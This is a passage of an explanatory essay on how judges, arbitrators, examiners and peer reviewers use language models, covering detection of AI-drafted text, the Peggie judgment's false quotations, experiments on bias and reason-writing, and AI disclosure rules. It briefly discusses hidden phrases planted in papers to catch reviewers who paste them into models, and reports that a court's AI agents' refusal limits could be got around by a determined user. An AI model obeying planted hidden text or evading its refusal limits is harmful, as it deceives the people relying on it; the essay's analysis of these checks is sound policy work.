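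The figures don't show that a quarter of the AI accusations were false, because the quarter covers every kind of misconduct, and neither a dismissal nor a finding against a student proves whether the accusation was true. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said that only about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, at most 600 confirmed breaches could have been of other kinds, which puts the total at about 1,200 or fewer. Adding the 1,500 dismissals would still account for less than half of the cases. Either the 90% is too high, as the university maintains, or many cases ended in some other way.

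Australian Catholic University switched off the AI indicator on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot. It told staff that they could still report suspected AI use but would have to provide supporting evidence (Australian Catholic University, 2025). Other universities kept the software but lost confidence in it. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a misconduct hearing that lasted about five minutes, at which someone told the student that they both knew detection was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

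Markers seem to get more benefit of the doubt than students. The university in the MBA student's case accepted the marker's denial, but the paramedic student at ACU had to produce dozens of pages of evidence.

### What a fabricated citation proves

Many people trust a fabricated citation more than a detector score as evidence of ghostwriting, because anyone can check that a case does not exist. That check doesn't show whether a model invented the case, and the chance of being wrong about that is calculated the same way as for a detector score.

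Suppose that models draft 2% of 100,000 rulings, and that 5% of the AI drafts and 0.1% of the rulings written by people contain an invented source. Then 100 AI drafts and 98 human rulings contain one, so about half of accusations based on an invented source would be wrong. If better models reduce the 5% to 0.5%, only 10 AI drafts will contain one, and about nine in ten such accusations will be wrong. An invented source therefore becomes weaker evidence of ghostwriting as models improve, if the human rate stays the same. These rates are made up, and no one seems to have measured the real ones for judgments.

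How likely an accusation is to be wrong depends heavily on the kind of error. A person can easily misquote a real case by paraphrasing it from memory and later mistaking the paraphrase for a quotation, or by copying someone else's mistake. The misquotation in LaPaglia's petition may have arisen like this. Accidentally inventing a complete case, with a name, a court and a reference number, is much harder. Several invented cases in one document are even stronger evidence, so the Québec court could reasonably infer that Jeanniot had used AI.

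Denials are not very reliable evidence for or against AI use. A Colombian lawyer who had cited non-existent laws and rulings told the country's Supreme Court that he had made a transcription error. His corrected filing cited more non-existent laws and rulings, and he then admitted using AI for both documents, according to Fasecolda, Colombia's association of insurers. But serious errors can have ordinary causes. In England, a lawyer complained that inaccuracies in a draft judgment by Mr Justice Sweeting suggested possible AI use. The judge said he had made the mistakes under pressure, and an investigation found no evidence of AI. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office (2026) announced a formal warning for his delays in delivering that judgment and another.

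Often a court doesn't need to know whether AI wrote a text. In May 2026 an English judge referred two solicitors and their firm to their regulator over false case citations that AI had apparently generated, according to Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*. Lawyers must check what they file, so it mattered little whether AI had in fact generated the citations. The source matters much more when the complaint is that a judge let something else make the decision.

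### The Peggie judgment

Sandie Peggie, a nurse at a hospital in Kirkcaldy, Scotland, objected in December 2023 to sharing a women's changing room with Beth Upton, a doctor who is a trans woman. Her employer, Fife Health Board, suspended her, and she sued both the board and Upton. On 8 December 2025 an employment tribunal led by Judge Sandy Kemp issued a 312-page judgment that upheld four complaints of harassment against the board and rejected her other claims, including all those against Upton.

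Paragraph 791 of the Peggie judgment stated that no protected characteristic, such as sex, belief or gender reassignment, takes precedence over another under Britain's Equality Act. It quoted an earlier appeal ruling as saying that the Act "does not create a hierarchy of protected characteristics". Maya Forstater, the campaigner who had brought the earlier case, said those words were not in the ruling. Scottish Legal News' *Judicial Office refuses to answer questions over fabricated quotes in Peggie judgment* also mentions a newspaper report of a second false quotation.

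Three days after the judgment, Kemp replaced the paragraph. The Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Certificate of Correction* (2025) describes the change as the correction of a clerical error. The new version quotes a real passage, which says that people with gender-critical beliefs are still subject to the law on harassment, and adds that this supports the same conclusion about hierarchy. The passage supports that conclusion much less directly than the invented sentence did. On 23 December Kemp made 11 more corrections. One was to the definition of a trans man, whom the judgment had described as "assigned as male" at birth, when the term means someone assigned female (PinkNews' *Sandie Peggie tribunal judge issues correction on definition of trans man* (2025)).

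Many people suspected AI. The barrister Katherine Anderson called the first quotation "apparently hallucinated" in a note for employers, *Sandie Peggie judgment* (2025). The Judicial Office refused to say how the invented words had got into the judgment. Ewan Kennedy, a retired lawyer and former part-time tribunal chair, then filed a formal misconduct complaint, arguing that the corrections went far beyond fixing clerical mistakes.

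Scottish Legal News' *Judge Kemp denies use of AI in Peggie judgment* quotes the reply sent on behalf of Judge Susan Walker, the president of the tribunals. Kemp denied using AI, and after making enquiries the president's office was "satisfied" that he had not used generative AI to draft the judgment. The false quotations had come from correspondence between Kemp and a judicial colleague. Kemp accepted that he was ultimately responsible for the content.

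This is an official finding, and no public evidence contradicts it. But the reply did not explain how the quotations got into the correspondence. The colleague may have written down a paraphrase that Kemp took for a quotation, or copied it from somewhere else, and outsiders cannot check these possibilities without the letters. So the suspicion remains, and if Kemp and his colleague did nothing worse than misremember a case, neither can easily end it.

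The appeal may not establish where the quotations originated either, because the judges could decide every remaining ground without finding out. In July 2026 an appeal judge allowed 13 of Peggie's 14 grounds to proceed, including one that Kemp exceeded his power to correct clerical errors, according to The Herald. He rejected the ground most closely related to how the tribunal had produced the judgment, which alleged apparent bias and a failure to carry out judicial duties properly. Peggie's lawyers plan to challenge the rejection at a separate hearing (STV News' *Sandie Peggie’s legal team claims tribunal applied ‘wrong legal analysis’*). The full appeal is due in 2027.

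### How much proof is enough?

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, as the Québec court did when it inferred that an arbitrator had relied on AI. Many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence before disciplining a judge, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to put numbers on these two higher standards. If we take them very roughly as 75% and 95%, we can calculate how common AI drafts must be before a flag from a detector that catches 90% of them would meet each standard by itself.

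| Standard | Rough probability | Base rate needed at f = 1% | Base rate needed at f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |

A flag from the best detectors might satisfy a civil court almost anywhere if these numbers held for judicial opinions, but nobody has established the 1 in 10,000 rate for them. The weight of a flag also depends heavily on how often the accused person's colleagues use models. If models drafted 60% of a court's rulings, any ruling picked at random would more likely than not be an AI draft, even without a test, but no fair tribunal would find against a judge on that basis. Evidence about the particular judge, such as a saved chat or a clerk's testimony, doesn't have this problem.

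The right standard also depends on the consequences. A lower standard is easier to justify when a flag leads only to a closer look, as at ICLR, than when someone loses a degree or a judgment.

### What could an accused decision-maker show?

The best evidence is usually a dated file. Colombia's Supreme Court upheld a complaint by a man on trial for sexual offences after his lawyers found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before closing arguments. The draft included an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. El Cronista reports that it also showed signs of AI, but these hardly mattered because the date showed that someone had written the conviction before the trial was over.

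The same kind of record can help clear an honest decision-maker. A word processor's version history might show a judgment growing over three weeks, with paragraphs that the judge moved or abandoned. Handwritten notes from the hearing, a marked-up thesis or emails to a clerk would help too. None of this is conclusive, since a person can retype a model's answer slowly, but few people would go to that trouble for every draft. However, plenty of honest people have no such record. A peer reviewer may type straight into the conference's website and keep nothing.

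Judges have a further difficulty because their notes and drafts are confidential and, on a panel, also reveal what colleagues thought. A senior judge could inspect them in private, but the public would then have to take that judge's word for the result, as in the Peggie case. An examiner suspected of not having read a thesis can answer questions about it, which is the most convincing defence, but an innocent judge usually can't do the same because the rule in *Morgan* usually prevents the losing side from questioning a judge.

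## Does an AI draft change what is decided?

A decision-maker who admits to using a model can still say that they had already made the decision and the model only put it into words. Jeanniot's account of his award was a version of this defence. The defence could be honest and still be wrong about the model's effect, because reading a draft may push someone towards a different outcome. Handing over the drafting may also remove a moment when they would have had second thoughts.

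### Opinions that won't write

American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify the outcome they favoured and can't. Judges commonly describe this as a safeguard, according to Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008). Oldfather quotes the appeal judge Richard Posner, who observed that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, because a writer who rereads it starts to imagine how an audience would react.

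A model can write a fluent opinion for either side of most cases. A judge who has picked the wrong winner and asks a model for the reasons will therefore probably get a draft that reads well and contains no warning of the mistake, whereas a good clerk might say that the argument doesn't work.

Oldfather thought that judges can decide cases without writing, and that writing does not always help. Judges rule on evidence in the middle of a trial without writing anything, and English judges have long given most of their reasons aloud. Psychologists have also found that putting a judgement into words can make it worse, an effect they call verbal overshadowing. Oldfather expected this mainly in decisions that depend on complicated facts and on impressions that are hard to put into words. In most other cases, he thought writing would improve the decision or do no harm. American courts gave up some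 of that benefit long before chatbots by letting clerks write the first drafts.

Sceptics reply that judges often reach a result first and find reasons for it later, in which case little is lost by delegating the reasons. There is good evidence that this happens. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which Chinese judges who had been influenced by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. In an American experiment by Spamann and colleagues, federal judges deciding an appeal in a war crimes case were more likely to rule against an unsympathetic defendant, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned his character.

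But the American judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. Their opinions show that written reasons can conceal what influenced a judge's decision, but they do not show what the judges would have decided if they had written their reasons first.

### Writing before deciding

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons before deciding changes a judge's decision. Chinese judges read about a poor man who hit and injured someone while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Half the judges wrote their reasons before deciding, and the other half decided first. The judges who wrote first awarded 183,490 yuan on average, about a third more than the 138,402 yuan the others awarded, and closer to what the law required. They were also less confident in their decisions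 (56% against 69%).

In another experiment, 145 judges decided whether a killing was manslaughter or self-defence. For half of them, the case file hinted that the defendant was a corrupt official, which had nothing to do with the charge. Judges who saw the hint gave harsher sentences if they decided straight away, but it made much less difference if they wrote their reasons first. A compulsory one-minute wait before deciding reduced the hint's effect about as much as writing did. With six groups of about 24 judges each, the comparison between writing and waiting is rough, but it suggests that writing helps mainly by making people think. A judge who thinks hard about a case and then asks a model to write the reasons may therefore decide almost as well as one who writes them.

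A judge who decides quickly and then has someone else write the reasons can end up more biased. In an experiment, Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that leaving the reason-writing to somebody else, as judges might to a clerk, reinforced the judges' biases.

None of those experiments used a language model, but a court in Shenzhen follows a procedure that matches the "it only worded my decision" defence. The judge makes an initial decision, a model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, predicted that this would amplify errors by strengthening the judge's existing beliefs. Their experiment with real judges is the closest anyone has come to testing the defence directly, but it produced mixed evidence and neither confirms nor refutes the defence.

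### Anchoring and automation bias

A model can also influence a decision-maker who has not yet settled on a result, through anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring is the influence of an initial figure or suggestion on a later judgement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites evidence of anchoring among professional judges. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

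*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures both how far the advice moves people's estimates and how often it leads them into error. For the first, the researchers divide the change in a person's estimate by that change plus the distance remaining to the AI's figure. Suppose an examiner would have given an essay 60, a model suggests 70, and the examiner settles on 66. The examiner moved 6 marks and stopped 4 short, so the measure is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6. This need not be a mistake, since the model's suggestion may reflect something the examiner missed. For the second, automation bias, the researchers therefore count only cases in which the person was right without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the person then gave a wrong answer after seeing its advice.

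Both measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's suggestion. Judges, examiners and reviewers rarely leave one. ICLR's new rule would provide one by requiring reviewers to submit their original assessment.

A model can shift a writer's opinions even when it doesn't recommend anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions participants gave in a survey afterwards.

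A professional assessing evidence may be harder to sway than a member of the public writing about social media. The researchers also deliberately made their assistant one-sided. The result seems most relevant to a peer reviewer who asks a model about a paper before forming a view. A judge who tells the model who should win will get a draft that favors that side, so the danger in that case is the one Liu and Li predicted.

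A model's leanings might sometimes correct a judge's. *Judge AI* gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. Relying on its draft might therefore change a judge's decision, either by leading the judge to treat an unpleasant defendant more fairly or by leading them to overlook a good reason for mercy.

### Do AI-assisted reviews affect which papers get accepted?

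Peer review offers the best data on outcomes, because ICLR publishes its scores and decisions along with the reviews. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% involved AI. On average, these reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than human reviews of the same papers.

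To test whether this affected acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper whose reviews were all human. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except for one. If a paper had human scores of 5 and 6 plus an AI-assisted review, for example, its match had a 5, a 6 and one other human score. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, those whose matched scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6. About 74% of borderline papers without an AI-assisted review were accepted.

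Some of GPTZero's labels must be wrong, because it flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT. At that rate, about one in ten of the 2024 reviews it flagged were probably written by people. Such errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The more serious problem is that the researchers matched papers but not reviewers, so, as with Pangram's ICLR 2026 figures, generous or hurried reviewers may simply have used models more. Russo Latona and colleagues also could not tell reviewers who had polished their own text from those who had pasted in a model's verdict.

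ICML's 2026 experiment avoided this problem by assigning its two policies at random, and found almost no difference in which papers were accepted. But many reviewers ignored the ban, and the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written differed by only 13 points between the groups. If AI help raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, that 13-point gap would change acceptance by only about 0.4 points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two results are compatible.

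### A model that comments on the reviewer's draft

In the studies of drafting, the model writes and the person checks, but ICLR reversed those roles in a large randomised trial on the reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read a finished review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer private comments. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might already answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms, and it had no access to the reviewer's scores.

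Researchers randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs, although the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

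The feedback had no significant effect on average scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that comments on a draft improve the reasons without changing the decision. With about 11,500 papers, the true effect on acceptance could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.3, so the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the average one that Russo Latona and colleagues found.

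The trial is stronger evidence about the reasons. Reviewers had formed their own view, written it down and scored the paper before the model commented, so they had done the work that delegated drafting would remove. They could also ignore the comments, and nearly three quarters left their reviews essentially unchanged.

### Recommendations that made people more accurate

A recommendation can improve a decision when it is easy to check. Los Angeles's main trial court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor wins because the debtor never responds. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should not have won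 at all.

Researchers built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the passage in the file that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and were 26% faster. One requirement was that the creditor must not ask for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint. Students without the assistant caught 11 of 18 violations of this requirement, and students with it caught 17.

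Students using the assistant showed some automation bias. They accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains outweighed the losses. The highlighted passages probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. An AI draft of a judgment is mostly free-form explanation, and it may cover questions like whether a witness was lying, which are much harder to verify than whether a debt is more than four years old.

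In the largest experiment with working judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers had built to search Pakistani cases and statutes, and training in how to use it. Another got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received both the chatbot and the training in using it. The median district, with a share of about 20%, resolved 6.3% more cases than it would have if no judges had received both. The rate of appeals did not rise.

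The size of this effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved nearly a third more cases while sending the chatbot about five prompts a week. The figure for appeals is also weak evidence that the decisions were sound, because it covers less than a year and we won't know how many decisions higher courts reverse for several more years.

Mehmood and colleagues also compared judges' opinions from before and after the training. A model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and the specific training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. But these ratings measure how well a judge explained a decision, so they can't show whether the other side should have won.

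Nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the point and wanted text written or edited. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from them. This last group is hard to reconcile with the defence that the model only puts the judge's decision into words, although the logs don't show how much of the answers the judges used.

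### Which uses have researchers tested?

The evidence is uneven across the five degrees of use, which range from correcting language to proposing the outcome. None of these studies isolates the effect of language correction on a decision, though there is little reason to expect a large one. The Québec pilot recorded only judges' own impressions.

Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting by a model cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while a summary alone improved neither speed nor quality. These results don't show what happens when a summary omits the argument that should have won. Research is the most common use in the Pakistani logs, but the trial did not separate the effects of research from those of drafting.

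The defence describes using a model to draft reasons for an outcome that is already settled. The evidence on this use is mainly the mixed Shenzhen result and the experiments on delegation that did not involve a model. Worledge and colleagues also cite a study in which 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality, but the students were not deciding cases.

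The evidence is most favourable for having the assistant propose the outcome, but only for checks with a clear right answer. None of these experiments covers an arbitrator weighing a contested contract or an examiner judging a thesis. The students in the Los Angeles study had up to ten minutes per case, and people with four minutes would have less time to notice when the assistant was wrong.

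## Do disclosure rules work?

People affected by a decision have good reason to want to know about a model's draft if it can change that decision. A disclosure rule requires a decision-maker to say whether and how they used AI. Such rules mostly bind authors, peer reviewers and lawyers, and courts have been reluctant to impose them on their own judges. Many of the people they bind seem to ignore them.

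### How much use triggers the duty

The last column of this table shows what each rule would require a judge to tell the parties if the judge decided a case, had a model draft the reasons, rewrote about a fifth of the draft and signed it. For ICLR, the column shows what a reviewer who worked the same way would have to tell the organisers.

| Rule | Start date | What triggers disclosure | What the judge or reviewer must tell |
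|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR's policy | 2026 conference | Any use of a model | That they used one |
| EU duty to inform people about high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Using such a system to help decide a person's case | That the court used the system |
| EU duty to label published text | 2 August 2026 | Publishing AI text on matters of public interest without proper human review | Nothing, if the judge reviewed the draft properly |
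| California's standard for rulings | 1 September 2025 | Using AI to create content for the public | Nothing, but the judge should consider it |
| California's rule for other court documents | 1 September 2025 | Publishing a document that consists entirely of AI output | Nothing |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | 8 October 2025 | No general trigger | Nothing |
| New York's interim court policy | October 2025 | No trigger | Nothing |

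ICLR's trigger for disclosure is the simplest, but it would suit courts badly because it would cover even the use of AI to anonymise finished judgments, which New Law Journal reported. Most of the American federal judges who answered Northwestern's survey had used an AI tool at work. If most rulings carried the same label, readers could not tell whether AI had corrected the punctuation or written the judgment.

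Readers would learn more if professionals had to disclose using a language model to draft their decisions. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center comes close to this by advising arbitrators to disclose any tool that materially helps with drafting, though each arbitrator has to judge what is material.

California considered a similar test and abandoned it. An early draft from the Judicial Council of California would have required courts to disclose AI use whenever AI output made up "a substantial portion" of a published work. The final *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires disclosure only if the work "consists entirely" of AI output, so anyone who rewrites a single sentence is exempt. When the rule does apply, the label is useful because it must identify the system and describe how the court used it.

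The rule also leaves out rulings. It covers court staff in all their work, but judges only outside their adjudicative role. Under a separate standard for rulings, judges "should consider whether to disclose" their use of AI. A judge could therefore publish a ruling written entirely by a model without disclosing it and still meet that standard, as long as the judge had considered disclosure.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, treats a model like any other aid to preparation. Judges must read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for what appears in their name, but they generally do not have to describe their research or preparatory work. If a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the guidance encourages the judge to ask about it and about any checks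 the litigant made, but the litigant has no corresponding right to question the judge.

New York has a similar imbalance. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) limits judges and staff to approved tools and requires them to take training and review whatever a model produces, but it does not require them to tell the parties when they use AI. Since 1 June 2026, lawyers in the state have also been able to use AI in court papers without disclosing it, as long as they check for fabricated material (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). Individual judges can still make their own AI rules for the lawyers who appear before them, so a judge could apparently require both sides to disclose their AI use without having to disclose their own.

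New York's preference for checking over disclosure is defensible, because outsiders can see when a lawyer has failed to check a citation but usually cannot tell when someone has used a chatbot without disclosing it.

Québec's courts have mostly restricted how judges may use AI. Their guidelines, dated August 2026, bar judges from using it to formulate the reasons for a decision. The other duties, as described in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), concern checking and confidentiality, not telling the parties. Judges who obey the ban have little to disclose, and a judge who secretly breaks it would be unlikely to disclose that. The ban may change, since the Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* links the guidelines particularly to the lack of an authorised, secure tool.

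The Superior Court of Québec, the province's main trial court, has also tried disclosure by the institution. Before its pilot, it published its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025), in which it listed what the AI agents would not do, including drafting any part of a judgment, and promised a public report on the results, which it later published. Few courts have been so open, but the framework did not provide for telling litigants whether the agents had played a part in their own cases. The court also promised in the framework that the agents would automatically refuse forbidden requests, but according to the later evaluation, a determined user could get around the limits.

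### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that could apply to an AI draft, and human review removes only one of them.

The labelling duty in Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) count the administration of justice among matters of public interest, but their discussion of this duty does not mention judgments. A court could argue that a judgment is meant to settle a dispute, not to inform the public. Awards that only the parties see, and comments that only a candidate sees, are not published.

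Under the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and check the facts, not just correct the grammar or approve the text at a glance. A judge who compares an AI draft with the case file would probably meet this standard and one who signs it unread would not, but their published judgments could look identical. The guidelines give academic peer review as one example of adequate human review, but models now write some of those reviews.

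The exemption also depends on when the review happens, which makes the label a poor guide to authorship. If someone uses AI to reformulate a text after the final human review, the exemption no longer applies. A judge who writes every word of a judgment, signs off and then has a model rephrase it might therefore have to label it, though the judge could avoid this by reading the text once more. Another judge could have a model write the whole judgment, review it carefully and publish it without a label.

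The other duty is in Article 26 of the Act (European Union, 2024), under which anyone using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. The European Commission's service desk classes software that drafts judgments or their reasoning as high-risk, under a heading that also covers alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to draft guidelines described by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not take a system out of this class.

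This duty was also due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It will be the strongest disclosure rule for judges among those compared here, but it has gaps. It protects natural persons, so a company that loses a lawsuit may not be told that AI was used. It also depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider intends. This makes it unclear how far the duty covers a judge who types a case into a general chatbot, which is the use outsiders are least likely to discover.

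Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act could make its disclosure duty easier to enforce, because it also requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A supervisor could compare these logs with what the court told the parties.

### One judge who explained, and two courts that did not

Judge Christopher McNall's disclosure in the *Evans* tax case was far more informative than a label. He had to decide which documents the British tax authority, HMRC, must hand over in 11 appeals with about £15 million at stake. In the last eight paragraphs of his First-tier Tribunal decision, he said he was using AI in a decision for the first time and explained why he thought the matter suited it. It was a self-contained procedural question, the parties had argued entirely in writing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He acknowledged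 that he was not generally obliged to explain any of this.

The explanation was useful partly because the parties could test it. He had used AI to summarise their documents, so each side could compare his account of its arguments with what it had written. But the parties had to trust him on other points. He wrote that he had used AI "principally" for summaries, without describing any other use, and he did not publish the summaries. The parties had agreed to a decision without a hearing, but he did not mention asking them about AI, and they would have read his explanation only after he had decided.

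Two courts in California have been much less open about Learned Hand, an "AI clerk" built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes pilots that began early that year. In Los Angeles, six civil judges and their research attorneys used it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. In Riverside, seven court attorneys had access and mostly drafted research memos. The court's head of administration said the attorneys did not use it for tentative rulings.

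Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI writes an entire document. Neither court would say whether plaintiffs knew it was testing the tool on their cases. A spokesperson in Los Angeles said the tests used motions that judges had already decided. The contract also allows tests on live cases, but CalMatters does not identify one in which the tool affected a ruling. If Los Angeles uses only decided motions, the tool cannot change those rulings, and the court could easily have told litigants so.

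Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology committee, said she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. The contract allows its use on motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials, requests for relief after a conviction, and petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. Court officials deny having plans for such uses.

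The public knows about these pilots largely because journalists requested the documents. Public-records laws let outsiders check a court that buys a tool, since the purchase leaves a contract. They help far less when a judge uses a free chatbot at home, and they generally do not cover private arbitrators or conference reviewers.

### How many people comply

Canada's Federal Court requires lawyers and litigants to declare AI-generated content in the documents they file. Ten months after imposing the duty, the court was posting YouTube videos in which judges explained how to comply. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that the court knew some people were not disclosing AI-generated content but did not know how many. Some may not have known about the rule, a problem the videos could fix.

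Evidence from outside the courts points the same way. A study that ran two detectors on American newspaper articles concluded that newspapers rarely disclose AI use, and PREreview revised its policy after seeing signs of undeclared use. More than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers who had worked under a total ban on AI use admitted breaking it. That figure is only a rough guide to how often people would fail to disclose permitted use. Failing to disclose may seem more trivial and so tempt more people, but disclosing AI use is also easier than avoiding it.

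No comparable figures exist for judges. McNall volunteered his explanation. Neals and Wingate gave theirs after a senator wrote to them, and Jeanniot gave his after the trouble with his award.

Incentives help to explain why reviewers may not disclose AI use. Suppose that admitting it brings closer scrutiny or a lower opinion of the review. If the chance that anyone discovers undisclosed use is p, a self-interested reviewer will stay silent unless the penalty is more than 1/p times as bad as those consequences. ICML's hidden-phrase test caught about one in five of the reviewers who, judging by the survey, broke its ban, so at that rate the penalty would have to be more than five times as bad. Without such a test, the chance might be one in 100, and the penalty would have to be more than 100 times as bad.

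Most people do not decide whether to disclose purely by weighing the penalty, and many disclose because they think it is right. The penalty has no effect on those people, so the rule depends on their honesty.

### Why the candid pay

When nobody can check disclosures, the people who make them are worse off than those who don't. A judge who admits using a model gives the losing side something to quote in an appeal and the press something to report. A colleague who used the same model for more of the work and didn't disclose it avoids both. McNall's careful account could have drawn more criticism than an undisclosed judgment written entirely by a model.

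Partial disclosure can mislead readers about the rulings that carry no label. If models draft 200 of a court's 1,000 rulings and judges disclose 40 of these, then 160 of the 960 unlabelled rulings, or one in six, are AI drafts. Readers who expect AI drafts to be labelled may trust those 160 more than they would without a disclosure rule. The labelled rulings may also be better than those 160, if the judges who disclose their use of AI are the ones who check its output most carefully.

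Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that a duty to disclose is worth having even if most breaches go unnoticed, because signs of AI drafting found later can then be evidence of a breach. In the Esquel case, the stray chatbot line did not prove that the judge had delegated his decision. But if he had been required to disclose AI drafting, the line and his silence together would have been strong evidence of a breach, even if nobody knew what he had asked the chatbot. The conviction might still have stood, but the judge would have had to explain himself.

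Arbitrators already have a comparable duty to disclose conflicts of interest. The parties often can't verify a disclosure when an arbitrator makes it, but an award can be overturned if an undisclosed conflict surfaces later. Undisclosed use of a language model may be harder to discover, because a chat with a model may leave no records that anyone else can find, while a business relationship usually leaves records with other people.

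A disclosure rule can also work inside an office, where the person entitled to know can ask questions. A rule that clerks and interns must tell their judge when they use AI is easier to enforce than a rule that judges must tell the public. Neals says his intern did not tell him. The English guidance already advises judges to discuss AI use with their staff.

This reply is convincing, but it justifies less than it seems to, because the people punished will mostly be careless ones who leave traces, and many of them will have broken another rule too. ICLR's 2026 policy was to reject papers whose authors had used models extensively without disclosing it, but the organisers would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims and invented references. Submitting either already breaches ICLR's code of ethics.

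Conferences could make the duty to declare model use easier to enforce by combining it with a hidden-phrase test. Reviewers could upload a paper to a model if they declared doing so, and a review that contained the hidden phrases without a declaration would be evidence of a breach. This would avoid the problem that kept ICML from acting on flags under its permissive policy, though reviewers could still evade the test. Litigants could not safely use this method to check whether a judge had pasted their submissions into a model, because the English guidance treats hidden text in court documents as a form of fake material.

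### Should people be able to refuse?

Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it. The EU's notice duty does not by itself let anyone refuse the use of AI, and McNall's explanation came too late for anyone to object. The GDPR's right against solely automated decisions does not help someone whose judge only had help from a model.

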